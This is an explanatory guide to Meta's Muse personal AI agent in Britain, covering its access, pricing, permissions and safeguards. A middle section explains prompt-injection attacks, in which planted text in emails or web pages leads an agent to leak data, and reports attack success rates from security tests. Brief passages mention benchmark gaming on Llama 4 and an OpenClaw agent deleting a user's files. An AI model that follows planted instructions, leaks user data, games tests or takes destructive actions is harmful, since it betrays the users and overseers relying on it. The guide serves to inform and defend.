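# Meta's Muse AI agent in the UK: access, permissions, payments and early results

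## What Muse is and how it reached the UK

Muse is Meta's personal AI agent. Meta, the American company that owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, released it in the United States on 8 September 2026 and opened it to adults in the UK on 24 November. People tell Muse what they want done, in ordinary language in a chat window, and it does it on websites and in the accounts they have let it use. It can send an email, book a trip, chase a refund or buy a present.

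An AI agent is software in which a language model plans steps, uses tools such as a web browser, checks the results and continues until the job is done or it needs the user. A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, like the one behind ChatGPT. CNET's *Meta’s New AI Agent Wants to Get Personal With You* defines agents more loosely, as bots meant to act autonomously on someone's behalf. That definition omits checking the results and asking the user, which matter a good deal once the software can spend money.

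### What an agent does that a chatbot doesn't

Suppose someone wants a birthday present for a sister who gardens. It must cost under £40 including delivery and arrive by Friday. A chatbot will list some ideas, but the person still has to check the shops. If the first pair of secateurs is out of stock and the second wouldn't arrive until Monday, they have to go back for more ideas.

To plan a task such as buying a present, an agent's model breaks the request into steps (search a few shops, discard anything over budget, look up delivery dates, bring back the best candidate) and picks the first. The agent then uses a tool. For example, it opens a browser on a shop's site and types in a search, and the contents of the results page go back to the model as new input. The model checks them against the request. If a pair of secateurs costs £38 but £4.99 for delivery takes the total over budget, the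 model has to choose another product, another shop or perhaps a different kind of present. Each round of choosing, acting and checking informs the next, and a routine errand can take dozens of rounds. The agent stops when the job is done or when it needs to ask the user before taking a step it may not take alone.

In the UK version of Muse, Meta requires a separate approval for each purchase, even if the shopper has already connected the store and saved a payment method. GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026) gives the example of an adult who asks Muse to find a gift, then closes the app while Muse compares options. Muse has to return to the user for approval at checkout.

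Muse runs on Muse Spark, a model that Meta was already using in Meta AI, its ordinary assistant, by July, according to Fortune (2026). The agent also has tools for carrying out tasks. At the US launch these were a browser, a file system and a terminal (a window for typed commands), according to TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop*, so Muse could fill in a form or build a spending tracker as well as talk about one. It works on its own virtual computer in Meta's cloud, so it can continue after the user closes the app. Meta also gives it more initiative than most chatbots have. *Introducing Muse* (2026), Meta's US launch post, includes the examples of turning a recipe video saved on Instagram into a grocery list and remembering friends' dietary restrictions before dinner invitations go out.

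The line between a chatbot and an agent is blurry. Many chatbots search the web before they answer, which is one turn of the same loop. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) describes Muse as more proactive and longer-running than a typical chatbot, which is a difference of degree. For a user, the bigger difference is that a chatbot's wrong answer does nothing until somebody acts on it, whereas an agent may already have acted on its mistake. Summer Yue, who works at Meta, gave a different agent, OpenClaw, access to her email and, by her account on X, it deleted files from her Mac.

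That is a reason to ask often, but Meta's executives told Axios at the US launch that people who have to approve every small action start approving by reflex, and the safeguard stops working. Meta therefore designed Muse to ask about sensitive actions and to carry out lower-risk ones without asking if the user has already authorised them. On the birthday errand, Muse would probably do most of the search without interrupting the user, then ask a question near the end.

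Some errands will also fail because the company running the website doesn't want agents using it. Resy, an American restaurant-booking service, has said it will delete the accounts of people who use agents.

### Muse Spark and the lab that makes it

Muse Spark comes from Meta Superintelligence Labs, a division that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, set up in summer 2025. Meta's earlier Llama models had a large and loyal following, but Llama 4 received mixed reviews. VentureBeat reports that the episode ended in admissions of gaming benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. Zuckerberg recruited Alexandr Wang, co-founder and chief executive of the data company Scale AI, to run the new division as chief AI officer. The two rebuilt Meta's AI team from scratch, and Fortune reported that some staff felt whiplash from the change. Zuckerberg says he wants to build "personal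 superintelligence", meaning AI that understands an individual's goals and preferences. Wang calls Muse an early but big step towards it.

The lab's first model, Muse Spark, came out on 8 April 2026. Kahn (2026), in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*, treated it as an indicator of how Zuckerberg's multibillion-dollar push into AI was going. A Meta executive quoted in Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark, first AI model under Alexandr Wang* (2026) said that Spark did not set a new state of the art but could compete with the leading labs' models at some tasks, such as processing health information. The company conceded a gap in coding, which is a weakness for an agent because much of what an agent does on a computer involves writing and running small pieces of code.

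Meta released version 1.1 on 9 July, with a focus on the abilities an agent needs. According to the DeepLearning.AI article *Meta Sparks A Price War*, the training emphasised managing context (keeping track of relevant details over a long job), operating computers and coordinating other agents. When 1.1 leads a task, it divides the work among subagents that run at the same time, which shortens the job. When it works under another agent, it keeps to its role and hands control back if a decision would exceed its permissions. Meta did not disclose the model's size, architecture, training data or methods.

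Muse Spark 1.3 followed on 2 September, six days before Muse went on sale to Americans. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026) reports that Meta claimed significant gains in coding and agentic tasks, and that Wang linked the update to personal agents. Meta's developer site also offers Muse Spark Open, a downloadable version with 816 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

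On 12 October, Meta introduced Muse Wonder and the more capable Muse Wonder Full. They are a new family of models rather than further versions of Spark. In a post reproduced in The Straits Times' *Meta says its new AI models on par with OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), Zuckerberg called Wonder "a much larger and more advanced class of models". Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) promotes the models mainly on two features. The first, Active Memory, carries useful information about a person from one conversation to the next. With the second, Active Focus, Meta now markets the agent's loop as a feature of the model. Keverenge (2026), in *Meta wants Muse to keep up with ChatGPT and Gemini*, explained that Active Focus keeps the model working on a hard task, has it try other approaches and recover from mistakes, and makes it check in before important actions.

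Meta has been vague about which of these models runs Muse today. Its US launch post named Muse Spark, without a version number, and called it the company's most capable model to date. That description fits 1.3, which was less than a week old, so 1.3 probably ran Muse at the US launch, though this is an inference. *Meta Launches Its Muse AI Agent in the UK* (Faisal, 2026) also named Muse Spark without a number when the British version opened. Meta's *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* said that Wonder would "soon" power experiences in Muse, starting with subscribers, and *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic* (Fried, 2026) also described this as a future change. Paying and free users in Britain may soon be talking to different models under the same name, but it is unclear whether any British subscriber has Wonder yet.

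Meta also uses the Muse name for products and models other than the agent. Muse Code is a coding product, Muse Image and Muse Video generate pictures and clips, and Muse Glimmer is a model whose weights Meta has released. A headline about Muse topping a benchmark may well concern a model that the Muse app does not use.

### From the US launch to the UK

Muse launched on 8 September on iOS, Android and the web, in the US only. It opened next in Canada, by 9 November at the latest. On that date, *Meta to launch Muse AI assistant in UK within weeks* (Ingham, 2026), published in the British magazine Business Matters, counted users in both countries. Ingham expected retail deals to come with the UK launch and noted that regulators were flagging risks to consumers.

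After a fifteen-day wait, Meta opened Muse in the UK on Tuesday 24 November, exactly eleven weeks after the US launch and three days before Black Friday. Faisal reported that anyone aged 18 or over could use it on iOS, Android, muse.ai or WhatsApp, and that Marks & Spencer, Sainsbury's and easyJet were among the British companies taking part from the first day. Meta put control in the headline of its UK announcement, *Introducing Muse in the UK: A Personal AI Agent You Control*. The US announcement in September had promised "The World's First Personal AI Agent Built for Everyone" and mentioned control some way down the text.

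Ingham gives a figure of 11 million Muse users in the US and Canada two months after the US launch, or about one resident in 35. According to a Fortune headline, Zuckerberg has said that over 10 million people used Muse, and that demand was so high he had to get the payments company Stripe to raise credit limits. A figure of 10 million downloads is also circulating. These figures measure different things, so they can't be read as a trend. Downloads include people who install the app and never open it, may count someone with a phone and a tablet twice, and leave out anyone who reaches Muse only through WhatsApp or a browser. The number of users is a better measure of popularity, but with no period given, it could include everyone who tried Muse once in September and never went back. None of the three is a UK figure, and Ingham's predates the British launch.

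### Was Muse the first?

Clifton (2026), in *Meta’s AI agent Muse launches in the UK*, a report for Politico, called Muse the first AI agent product that a Big Tech company had launched in the country. That is true only if "Big Tech" excludes OpenAI and means the older companies Apple, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, as it does for many journalists. OpenAI opened Operator, an agent that used a web browser on the user's behalf, to British subscribers on its most expensive ChatGPT plan in February 2025, about 21 months before Muse arrived. Muse was therefore not the first general-purpose agent that a British consumer could pay for.

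Even then, Google complicates Clifton's claim. In an October survey of Muse's rivals, Keverenge named OpenAI's Dots, a set of always-on agents within ChatGPT, and described Google as steadily turning its assistant, Gemini, into an agent. Keverenge didn't say whether either was available in Britain, so the survey can't confirm or refute the claim. A company that gradually adds agent features to an existing chatbot also has no single launch date to compare with 24 November, so whether it was first depends on which feature counts as making the chatbot an agent. Muse launched all at once as a separate, named product, and Clifton's claim is most plausible if it refers to that kind of launch.

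Meta's global slogan, which calls Muse the world's first personal agent built for everyone, needs an even more generous reading. Meta compared Muse with "other agents" in the same post, and Yue had trouble with OpenClaw, an earlier agent, before Muse existed. The claim therefore depends on "for everyone", by which Meta means that Muse requires no technical experience.

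## Who can use Muse in the UK, on which devices and at what price

Muse users must be 18 or over, whether they use the app, the website or WhatsApp. Basic use is free, and heavier users can pay for a subscription. Subscriptions cost $20 or $100 a month at the US launch, but reports of the British launch give no price in pounds.

### The adults-only rule

GeekRadar and KBY Technologies' *Meta Muse AI Agent UK Launch* (2026) both report the age limit, but neither describes an age check. It is unclear whether Meta accepts the date of birth that Muse users enter, estimates their age from their behaviour, or requires proof such as a passport or a face scan.

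The best clue to how Muse checks age is how Meta sets up accounts for its other products. According to Meta's instructions for its AI glasses, a new user must give an email address, a name and a birthday, and be at least 13 in most regions. Meta's UK terms for devices such as virtual reality headsets also let a parent create an account for a child aged 10 to 12 (Meta, 2025). A British Meta account therefore doesn't show that its owner is an adult, so Muse needs a further test, even if that only means looking at the birthday on file. That test should stop a 15-year-old who gave their real birthday, but one who claimed to be 19 would probably pass unless Meta also looks for signs that the birthday is false, as it does on Instagram.

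Payment details wouldn't confirm a user's age either, because British banks issue debit cards to schoolchildren. Age checks may be weakest on WhatsApp, which accepts users from the age of 13 and identifies them by phone number.

It is also unclear what happens if Meta finds that a Muse user is a minor. A 15-year-old is allowed a Meta account, so the obvious step would be to withdraw only Muse. It is unclear what would then happen to an order in progress or to the logins stored on the agent's virtual computer. The same questions apply to an adult whom Meta mistakes for a teenager, who would also need to know how to appeal.

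Meta's US launch post offers no reason for an adults-only agent, and doesn't mention the limit at all. The reasons below are therefore inferences.

Contract law is the most likely reason for the age limit. Muse buys things, and in most of the UK a contract doesn't usually bind a buyer under 18 unless it is for necessities such as food or ordinary clothes. Scotland generally sets the age at 16. If a 15-year-old's agent booked a £300 hotel room, the hotel might struggle to enforce the booking, and retailers would have good reason to avoid an agent that brought them underage buyers.

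Data protection gives Meta another motive for the age limit. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK data protection regulator, has a Children's Code that requires online services to give under-18s strong privacy settings by default. An agent that reads a person's inbox and remembers what it finds would have difficulty meeting those standards. But the code still applies to a service with an age limit in its terms if children are likely to use it anyway, so Meta gains much less from the age limit if it doesn't enforce it.

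The case for the Online Safety Act is weaker. Parliament passed it in 2023 mainly with social networks, search engines and pornography sites in mind, and it is debatable how much of it applies to a private agent.

The age limit probably didn't originate in UK law, though UK law may have given Meta a reason to keep it. According to iClarified's *Meta Launches Muse, a Personal AI Agent That Handles Everyday Tasks* (2026), Muse was already limited to people aged 18 and over at its US launch. The problem with minors' contracts also exists in both countries.

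Under this rule, children can't have their own Muse, but the agent will still receive plenty of information about them through their parents. Meta's suggested uses include sorting out the school calendar, and in its British demonstration Muse searches a sample inbox for messages from a school.

### Signing up, and choosing between the app, the web and WhatsApp

Muse seems quick to set up. In *How to get started with Meta's new AI agent, Muse*, Bell (2026) used the US version for a few days and found there was very little to learn.

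A new user installs the app or opens muse.ai and logs in. Meta's launch post doesn't specify the type of login, but it is probably a Meta account, which people can create from an email address or an existing Facebook or Instagram account. Users can then give their Muse a name, a look and a personality. Faisal counts hundreds of voices, including a range of British accents. The app also suggests outside accounts to connect. New users can skip most of these accounts and add them later. One reason to wait is that the British launch came amid continuing security concerns about what user data the agent may be accessing, as Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Meta expands Muse to the U.K.*

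The choice of device matters less for Muse than for most software, because Muse runs and keeps its data on a virtual computer, which Meta calls the Muse Secure VM. The phone or laptop is mainly for sending requests and viewing results. An old, slow phone shouldn't make Muse any slower at comparing hotels, and a user should be able to ask for something on a phone and look at the result on a laptop.

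The US version of the phone app has a Goals tab, where Muse plans long projects and tracks their progress, and an Ideas tab for suggestions that the user didn't ask for. At the US launch, the iPhone app required iOS 18 or later, which rules out the iPhone X and older models. The British app probably has the same requirement.

Anyone whose phone is too old can use Muse.ai instead. The site also suits tasks that need a larger screen, such as reading a long itinerary or using an interactive dashboard that Muse has built. Muse works in a separate browser from the user's own, but people can view Muse's browser, take it over or stop the task. This is easier on a monitor than on a phone, especially if they have to finish a form themselves.

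Muse also has a Mac app. Hutchinson covered its release in *Meta expands Muse agent connections, launches Muse for Mac* (2026), two months before Muse came to Britain. GeekRadar doesn't include the app in its list of ways to use Muse in the UK, so British Mac owners may have to use the website for now. Meta plans to bring Muse to its AI glasses in the coming months.

In WhatsApp, Muse works as an ordinary chat. This is the most convenient way to make a short request ("find me a train to Leeds before ten on Saturday") or ask a quick follow-up question, and people who already have WhatsApp open all day may rarely need anything else. Long jobs are harder to supervise there because the plan, questions and results all scroll past in one column. It is unclear how many of the app's controls Meta has reproduced in WhatsApp. The app or website is safer for a purchase with several items.

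Disconnecting Muse from WhatsApp, deleting the chat and erasing what the agent has stored about a person are separate actions, all covered in a guide for Mexican readers, *¿Cómo desactivar Muse de WhatsApp?* (Franco, 2026). Deleting the chat probably doesn't erase the agent's memory, because that is stored on the virtual computer.

### How far the free allowance goes

Meta says Muse is free for most of what people need. In the US, Meta measures use in tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. An English word averages a little more than one token. Zuckerberg said the free allowance is 100 million tokens a week, according to Gizmodo's *Meta’s Muse Let Me Waste a Mind-Boggling Amount of Free Compute*.

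Just after the launch, a Gizmodo reporter tried to use up the weekly allowance on a free US account. Muse drew a portrait in code, composed a tune, built two video games and put everything on a website. It then produced 50 variations on the tune, each with an animation. By Muse's own count, all of this used about 6% of the allowance. The total reached about 11% after Muse built a third game, in 3D, which took several attempts to get working, and an imitation Mac desktop that ran in a browser.

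If the allowance was 100 million tokens, the first batch of jobs used about 6 million and the last two used about 5 million. The number of requests is therefore a poor guide to how many tokens a person will use. Most of the reporter's requests were quick and used few tokens, and the heavy use probably came from getting one difficult thing to work.

Shopping uses tokens differently from building games, because at each step the model has to read the request, its notes on the job so far and the latest web page. If that takes 25,000 tokens a step, and finding a birthday present takes 40 steps, the errand would use a million tokens. That is 1% of the weekly US allowance, so a user could run 100 such errands a week. If the shops' pages are long and the average is 100,000 tokens a step, the user could run 25. These step sizes are guesses, and Meta may not count text in full if the model has already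 read it once.

Standing tasks could use more of the allowance. GeekRadar points out that a request to keep looking for a gift can outlive the chat where it began. Suppose Muse checks a price every hour, and each check takes four steps of 25,000 tokens. It would use 100,000 tokens an hour, or 16.8 million a week, which is about a sixth of the allowance, for one item that the user may have forgotten about. Six such tasks would use all of it. A daily check, which is enough for most purchases, would use 0.7% of the allowance per task.

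It is unclear whether British users get the same 100 million tokens. KBY Technologies cites the BBC's technology editor, who tried Muse for a week before the UK launch and reported that it was free only up to a point, after which subscriptions start. Users can check their allowance by asking Muse, as Gizmodo's reporter did. The answer included the reset date, which was a week after the launch. It is less clear what happens to a half-finished job when the tokens run out, so it is risky for someone close to the limit to rely on Muse for a trip that must be booked that evening.

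### What the paid plans cost

Muse launched in the US with two paid plans, which TechRepublic lists as Power, at $20 a month, and Maximum, at $100. Each includes extra tokens for people who want to do more with Muse, but it is unclear how many. Subscribers are also due to get Meta's newer Wonder models first.

The British plans may have different names, and converting the dollar prices gives only a rough idea of what they cost. At an illustrative rate of $1.30 to the pound, $20 is £15.40 and $100 is £77. American prices usually exclude sales tax, but British consumer prices include 20% VAT, which would raise these to about £18.50 and £92. Meta may well have chosen rounder numbers. The subscription screen will show the actual price. Some companies charge more for subscriptions bought through Apple's or Google's store, so readers may want to compare the prices in the app and on muse.ai before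 paying.

Most people probably won't need to pay. Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, told Axios at the US launch that the free tier should be enough for the vast majority of users and that subscriptions help cover the computing costs of the heaviest ones. His claim is more believable because it discourages people from upgrading, and Gizmodo's experiment supports it. Users can check for themselves by using Muse normally for two or three weeks and asking it at the end of each week what percentage of their allowance they have used. Someone who never passes 30% wouldn't benefit from a bigger allowance.

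The free tier may become less generous. Muse carried no advertising at the US launch, and Wang said Meta was exploring ways to earn money from commerce. Meanwhile, Meta is spending heavily on data centres. Gizmodo cites an April projection of $145 billion in capital expenditure for 2026 and a 91% fall in free cash flow between the first and second quarters. It expects Meta to change Muse's pricing eventually.

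Anyone who subscribes should read the British terms rather than rely on an American guide. Meta changed its UK terms before the launch, after talks with the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law. The CMA said the changes made the terms fairer to consumers. According to Radar Digital's *Meta Muse arrives in the UK after changes required by the CMA* (2026), the CMA didn't say which clauses had changed, so it is unclear whether they include those on renewing and cancelling a plan.

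## Connecting accounts and deciding what Muse may do

Before a user connects any accounts, Muse can search the web and write text, much like a chatbot. Most of the errands Meta advertises require connected accounts. SiliconANGLE, a technology news site, lists email, calendar, financial, health and fitness, and smart-home apps among the services Muse has to connect to. A user who connected all of them would give one agent access to information about much of their daily life.

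Meta published a guide to permissions for the UK launch, *Muse Now Available in the UK: Muse Does the Work, You Stay in Control*, and GeekRadar reports its main points. Meta's fuller explanation of the underlying system dates from September and describes the US version, but the UK version probably uses the same system.

### The Muse Secure VM

At the US launch, Meta said that each user's Muse runs on its own virtual machine (VM), a computer simulated in software. One physical computer can run many VMs, each with its own files and memory. Meta said that other users' agents cannot reach a user's VM, which also stores that user's data and logins. *What is Meta Muse?*, a guide from the software company eesel AI, describes it as a Linux computer with its own browser, storage and memory.

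If a mother asks Muse for the date of her son's school trip, her phone passes the request to her VM. Muse searches her inbox from there and retrieves the matching emails to the VM. According to eesel AI, data leaves the VM only for model inference (running the language model) and telemetry (technical reports on how the software is performing). Muse therefore sends the text of the school's email to the language model, which runs elsewhere, and uses the model's output to give her the date in the chat. Her emails, the chat and anything Muse remembers about the trip remain stored on the VM.

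Meta says it doesn't share the contents of the VM with its advertising systems. Social Media Today reports that Moxie Marlinspike, co-founder of the private messaging app Signal, advised on the separation of data. Marlinspike also helped to design WhatsApp's encryption, but the ordinary Muse VM doesn't offer the same guarantee as a WhatsApp message between friends. Meta has promised a second version, Muse Confidential VM, that encrypts everything with a key only the user holds, "so not even Meta can access it". This implies that Meta can access the ordinary version, and that its policies and internal controls keep its staff out. Axios reported in September that Meta aimed to release the confidential version before the end of the year.

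### Logging in without showing Muse the password

One of the two common ways to give an agent access to an account is for the user to sign in on the provider's own page. The provider then issues a code that lets the agent do only certain things, and the agent never handles the password. Large email providers normally use this method, and Muse probably connects to email this way, since users can let it read messages without letting it send them.

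Many shops have no such arrangement, so Muse has to log in through the website like a customer. The user opens Muse's browser and types the password into the shop's login form. In the US version, the password goes into secure storage on the VM, and Muse can use it later without seeing it. Mathrubhumi, an Indian newspaper, reports that Muse works with surrogate tokens, which are meaningless placeholders that separate software replaces with the real password when the login form goes to the shop. A stranger who tricked Muse into revealing what it had would get only the placeholder.

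Users should type passwords into the login form rather than the chat, which the model reads. In September, Meta promised support for the password manager 1Password so that Muse could use logins people had saved there.

Hiding the password stops a thief from taking it and trying it on the customer's bank, but it doesn't do much to protect the account itself. Once Muse has logged in to a shop, it can look at old orders or change the delivery address, just as the customer could, and it could cancel the wrong order.

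### From reading an inbox to sending from it

A permission, such as letting Muse read an inbox, lasts until it expires or the user changes it, while an approval covers only one action, such as sending a particular email.

She starts by connecting her email account and allowing Muse to read it. Meta lets British users grant permission to read email without granting permission to send it. Muse finds an email from the school saying that the class is going to a museum on Thursday and the teacher needs a reply by Monday. Muse can tell her this and write a suggested reply in the chat, but she has to send it herself.

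If she also grants permission to send, Muse can reply from her address. Meta says Muse checks with the user before sensitive actions such as sending an email, so it still has to show her each reply and get her approval before sending it. Permission to post on a social media account would presumably work the same way, though Meta's example is email.

Next she can decide how much Muse may do before it has to ask. Axios reports that in the US version, a permission can cover a single task, service or transaction, or last for a set period. For example, she might let Muse answer the school about the trip until Thursday and leave its other permissions unchanged. A narrow permission takes a little longer to set up, but it limits the damage if Muse misunderstands her or somebody deceives it. She still has to approve each purchase separately.

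Letting Muse read email deserves careful thought, even if it can't send any, because most inboxes hold bank letters, medical results, password-reset links and other people's private news. GeekRadar similarly says that permission to read an account is less noticeable than a purchase. Someone who mainly wants help with school and shopping could use a second email address for those and connect only that one.

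Muse's access to shop accounts is less predictable than its access to email. GeekRadar found that customers can connect their accounts at some of Meta's British partners, which lets Muse look up a booking or reorder something. At others, Muse just uses the shop's website. Customers therefore can't tell from Meta's list of partners how much of their shopping history Muse will see.

The mother can reduce Muse's access or disconnect her email at any time, which stops Muse from reading new messages. This probably doesn't erase what Muse has already read and remembered, so she may also want to tell Muse to forget particular things, which Meta says it will do. If she signed in through her email provider, she can usually cancel the access in the provider's security settings too. That is worth doing if she suspects a problem, because it doesn't depend on Muse.

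### Watching a task and stopping it

Muse keeps an activity log of its actions and permissions. Meta describes the US version's log as a complete record of what Muse has done and plans to do. The plans are more useful while a task is running. If the log shows that Muse is about to email the school and the other parents, the mother can correct the plan before the approval request arrives.

She can also open a live view of Muse's browser, which shows details the log might leave out, such as which boxes Muse ticked on a form. She can take over from this view, which makes sense when a site requires a password or security code, or when Muse keeps choosing the wrong date. She can then hand the browser back.

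Stopping a task prevents further actions but does not undo earlier ones. For example, it does not recall an email Muse has sent, and a half-completed order may still be in a shop's basket. It is a good idea to read the log from the beginning afterwards and undo any unwanted actions by hand where possible.

These controls suit errands that take a few minutes while the user is watching. They are weaker for recurring jobs, which Muse keeps in an area called a Space, because these can continue for days with the app closed. For those jobs, the user depends on whatever checks Muse's actions at the time and on the log afterwards.

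### Sentinel, the agent that checks Muse

Meta gave the checking job to a second agent called Sentinel. It runs on the same VM as Muse, but Meta separates the two at the system level so that Muse can't simply switch Sentinel off or rewrite its rules. Tarek Sheasha, a vice-president at Meta Superintelligence Labs, explained the design in a technical post at the US launch, *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026). He wanted to show readers how, and how much, they could trust the agent. According to SiliconANGLE's summary, the VM keeps trusted data away from the internet and from the part of the agent that can take action.

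Sentinel checks every action Muse proposes before it reaches the internet. It compares the action with the policies the user has already authorised, then allows it, blocks it or asks the user for approval. Sentinel should let Muse look up the museum's opening hours, but a reply to the school would need the mother's approval. If Muse tried to upload her inbox to a website she had never heard of, no policy should cover it, and Sentinel should block the upload or at least ask her.

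With this arrangement, a mistake by Muse causes harm only if Sentinel also fails to block it. But Sentinel can only be as strict as the policies it enforces. If the mother has told Muse to answer anything from the school, a harmful reply to a forged school email could look like an action she authorised. Sentinel's reliability also depends on how far it uses a language model of its own rather than fixed rules, which are hard to manipulate with misleading text. A model that reads the same text as Muse might make the same mistake.

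### Why planted text can fool an agent

Sentinel exists largely because of prompt injection, in which someone plants text in a web page or message to make an agent follow their instructions. A language model receives the user's request and the contents of a web page as one continuous text. Developers train models to treat the request as instructions and the page as information, but no known method makes this reliable. A model that reads "forward this to everyone you know" in an email usually understands, as a person would, that it can ignore the sender's instruction, but it occasionally follows it.

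Muse can be manipulated by planted text because strangers write so much of what it reads. Anyone who knows a user's email address can send text to their inbox, and on shopping sites, sellers and customers write the product descriptions and reviews. The user may never see the planted text, particularly if Muse reads forty pages and reports on only one.

Meta's Agents Rule of Two, a guideline for developers, helps to show how risky a set of permissions is. It covers three abilities: reading material from untrusted sources, accessing private data, and changing things or communicating with the outside world. Under the guideline, until researchers find a dependable defence against prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these abilities in one session unless a person supervises it. The reasoning is that an attacker needs the first to give the agent instructions, the second to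 reach something worth stealing, and the third to get it out.

With a connected inbox and a browser, Muse has all of them, so Meta's own guideline requires approvals for the product to be acceptable. The guideline also shows why a read-only inbox is less safe than it sounds. Muse can't send email from it, but could still pass on what it reads by submitting a form on a stranger's website. For a sensitive job, such as going through medical letters, it would be safer to ask for a summary and keep Muse off the web while it works. When Muse is searching unfamiliar shops, it is safer to disconnect the inbox.

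Besides approvals and Sentinel, Meta designed its systems to quarantine threats before they reach the model's context window (the text it is working from), according to Upstox, an Indian investment platform with a news service. But Mathrubhumi reports that prompt injection sometimes got past the guardrails in tests before the US launch.

### How often attacks on the model succeed

The most detailed figures are for the language model, Muse Spark, tested without Sentinel or the rest of Muse. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) covers the July version and includes several prompt injection tests.

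In AgentDojo, a public test, an agent does ordinary tasks with tools such as email and banking while an attacker tries to make it transfer money, leak data or do something else harmful. Meta used 949 pairings of 97 ordinary tasks with 35 malicious ones. The attacker, a program that revised its planted text after each failure, succeeded on the first attempt in 0.7% of pairings and within five attempts in 2.5%. Against Muse Spark 1.0, released three months earlier, the figures were 11.9% and 33.8%.

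Gray Swan, an outside security company, ran its own private test using attacks from a collection it already knew to be strong. Individual attacks succeeded 0.3% of the time. When Gray Swan tried 100 different attacks on each target, at least one worked on 23.8% of targets.

Muse Spark 1.1 did much worse on long programming jobs. In a test of 50 realistic tasks, Meta planted text in documentation that a coding agent would normally consult, to try to make the agent leak a dummy access key. The attack succeeded 24.2% of the time with one attempt and 68.2% with five. It never succeeded in a simpler test with 21 short tasks in 294 combinations. Meta concluded that the model's own resistance wasn't enough and that this kind of attack remained unsolved for coding agents.

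The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded, so lower is better. The rival models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

| Test | Muse Spark 1.0 | Muse Spark 1.1 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, 1 attempt | 11.9% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 1.2% | 3.2% |
| AgentDojo, 5 attempts | 33.8% | 2.5% | 1.8% | 3.7% | 9.8% |
| Gray Swan, 1 attack | 6.1% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.8% | 1.0% |
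| Gray Swan, 100 attacks | 66.6% | 23.8% | 9.6% | 30.8% | 45.5% |
| Long coding jobs, 1 attempt | no result | 24.2% | 1.5% | 51.5% | 91.9% |
| Long coding jobs, 5 attempts | no result | 68.2% | 8.3% | 97.7% | 99.5% |

AgentDojo is the test closest to what a Muse user does, and its result is good. The coding result still matters because Muse also handles long jobs with many documents and, in the US version, has a terminal. The gap between the short and long programming tasks suggests that a model can seem immune in a simple test but fail in a messier one.

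Even a low success rate can harm many people when an attack easily reaches many agents. If a criminal planted the same text where 100,000 unprotected agents would read it, a success rate of 0.3% would mean 300 victims. This is only an illustration, since Gray Swan's attacks were unusually strong and Muse isn't unprotected. Meta recommended that developers put the model in an isolated workspace, restrict its tools and filter outgoing data, and the Secure VM and Sentinel more or less implement that recommendation. The real rate for Muse should therefore be lower, though these tests can't show by how much.

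The tests also predate Muse Spark 1.3 and Muse Wonder. The fall between 1.0 and 1.1 gives some reason to expect later versions to resist attacks better, but each new model still needs to be tested. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Meta, divides defence among the model, its guardrails, the software that runs it and its tools in its *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026). The brief still ends with a list of unsolved technical problems.

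### How often Muse should ask

Requiring approval for every action is less cautious than it seems, even if every other safeguard can fail, because people stop reading the requests. Someone who gets 30 requests a day, of which one a month is harmful, will see about 900 requests for each one they should refuse. By then, tapping "approve" is a habit, as Meta's executives warned at the US launch.

Evidence from coding agents supports them up to a point. Anthropic said in March 2026 that users of its agent Claude Code approved 93% of the permission requests they saw. Users may have been right to approve most of them, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness, but it shows that the requests seldom change the outcome. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026), Anthropic also found that new users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so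 in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to supervise the agent as it works instead of approving each action in advance.

Replacing approvals with supervision makes sense for a programmer who is watching the agent work, but less sense for a Muse user. Muse is useful largely because people can close the app and do something else, so those who turn off approvals usually aren't supervising it either.

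Another option is to let the model decide when a risk is serious enough to mention. Meta tested this too, in 107 workspaces that contained a hidden hazard, a reckless instruction or both. Muse Spark 1.1 pointed out the hazard in 90% of runs, and when it detected one, it avoided the harmful action 98% of the time. Most of its failures came from not detecting the hazard. On a harder set of 23 tasks, in which the agent could also ask a simulated user questions, its overall safety score dropped from 90.7% to 35.3%, though so few tasks give only a rough estimate. An approval rule that covers every outgoing email still works when the model misses a hazard.

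Approvals are therefore best used for actions that are hard to undo or that send information to someone else, such as emails, posts, deletions and account changes. Searching and comparing can usually go ahead without them. With fewer requests, people have more patience to check each one properly, which takes a few seconds. For an email, that means reading the address as well as the message, because an accurate reply can still go to the wrong person.

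For the first week or two, a new user could connect one account, give Muse read-only access and check the log every evening. They could hold off on giving it permission to send until they want it to send a particular email.

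## Giving Muse a shopping, travel or household task

A request to Muse should specify the item, a spending limit, a deadline and what to do if the first choice is unavailable. Muse may not need one of these details until an hour after the user has closed the app, and if it is missing, Muse has to guess or wait for an answer.

### Wording the request

"Find me some walking boots" doesn't specify a size, budget or delivery date. A better request would be: "Find waterproof walking boots in a women's UK 6 for £100 or less including delivery, to arrive by Friday 11 December. If nobody has that size in stock, show me two alternatives and don't prepare an order."

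"UK 6" matters because American and European shops number their sizes differently. People are most likely to leave out the last sentence, and without it Muse may treat a near match as good enough. GeekRadar points out that the total can look right even when the shoe size is wrong, so a user who checks only the price won't notice the mistake.

It also helps to separate requirements from preferences. If a request has eight conditions and no product meets them all, Muse has no basis for choosing which one to drop. Wording such as "must be waterproof, ideally brown" shows which condition matters more. People can also rule out actions they don't want, such as opening a new shop account or starting a free trial to get a discount.

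The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* reports that the US version of Muse remembers preferences from one session to the next. This saves typing, but remembered facts go out of date. For example, a parent who told Muse a child's shoe size in September should give it again in March.

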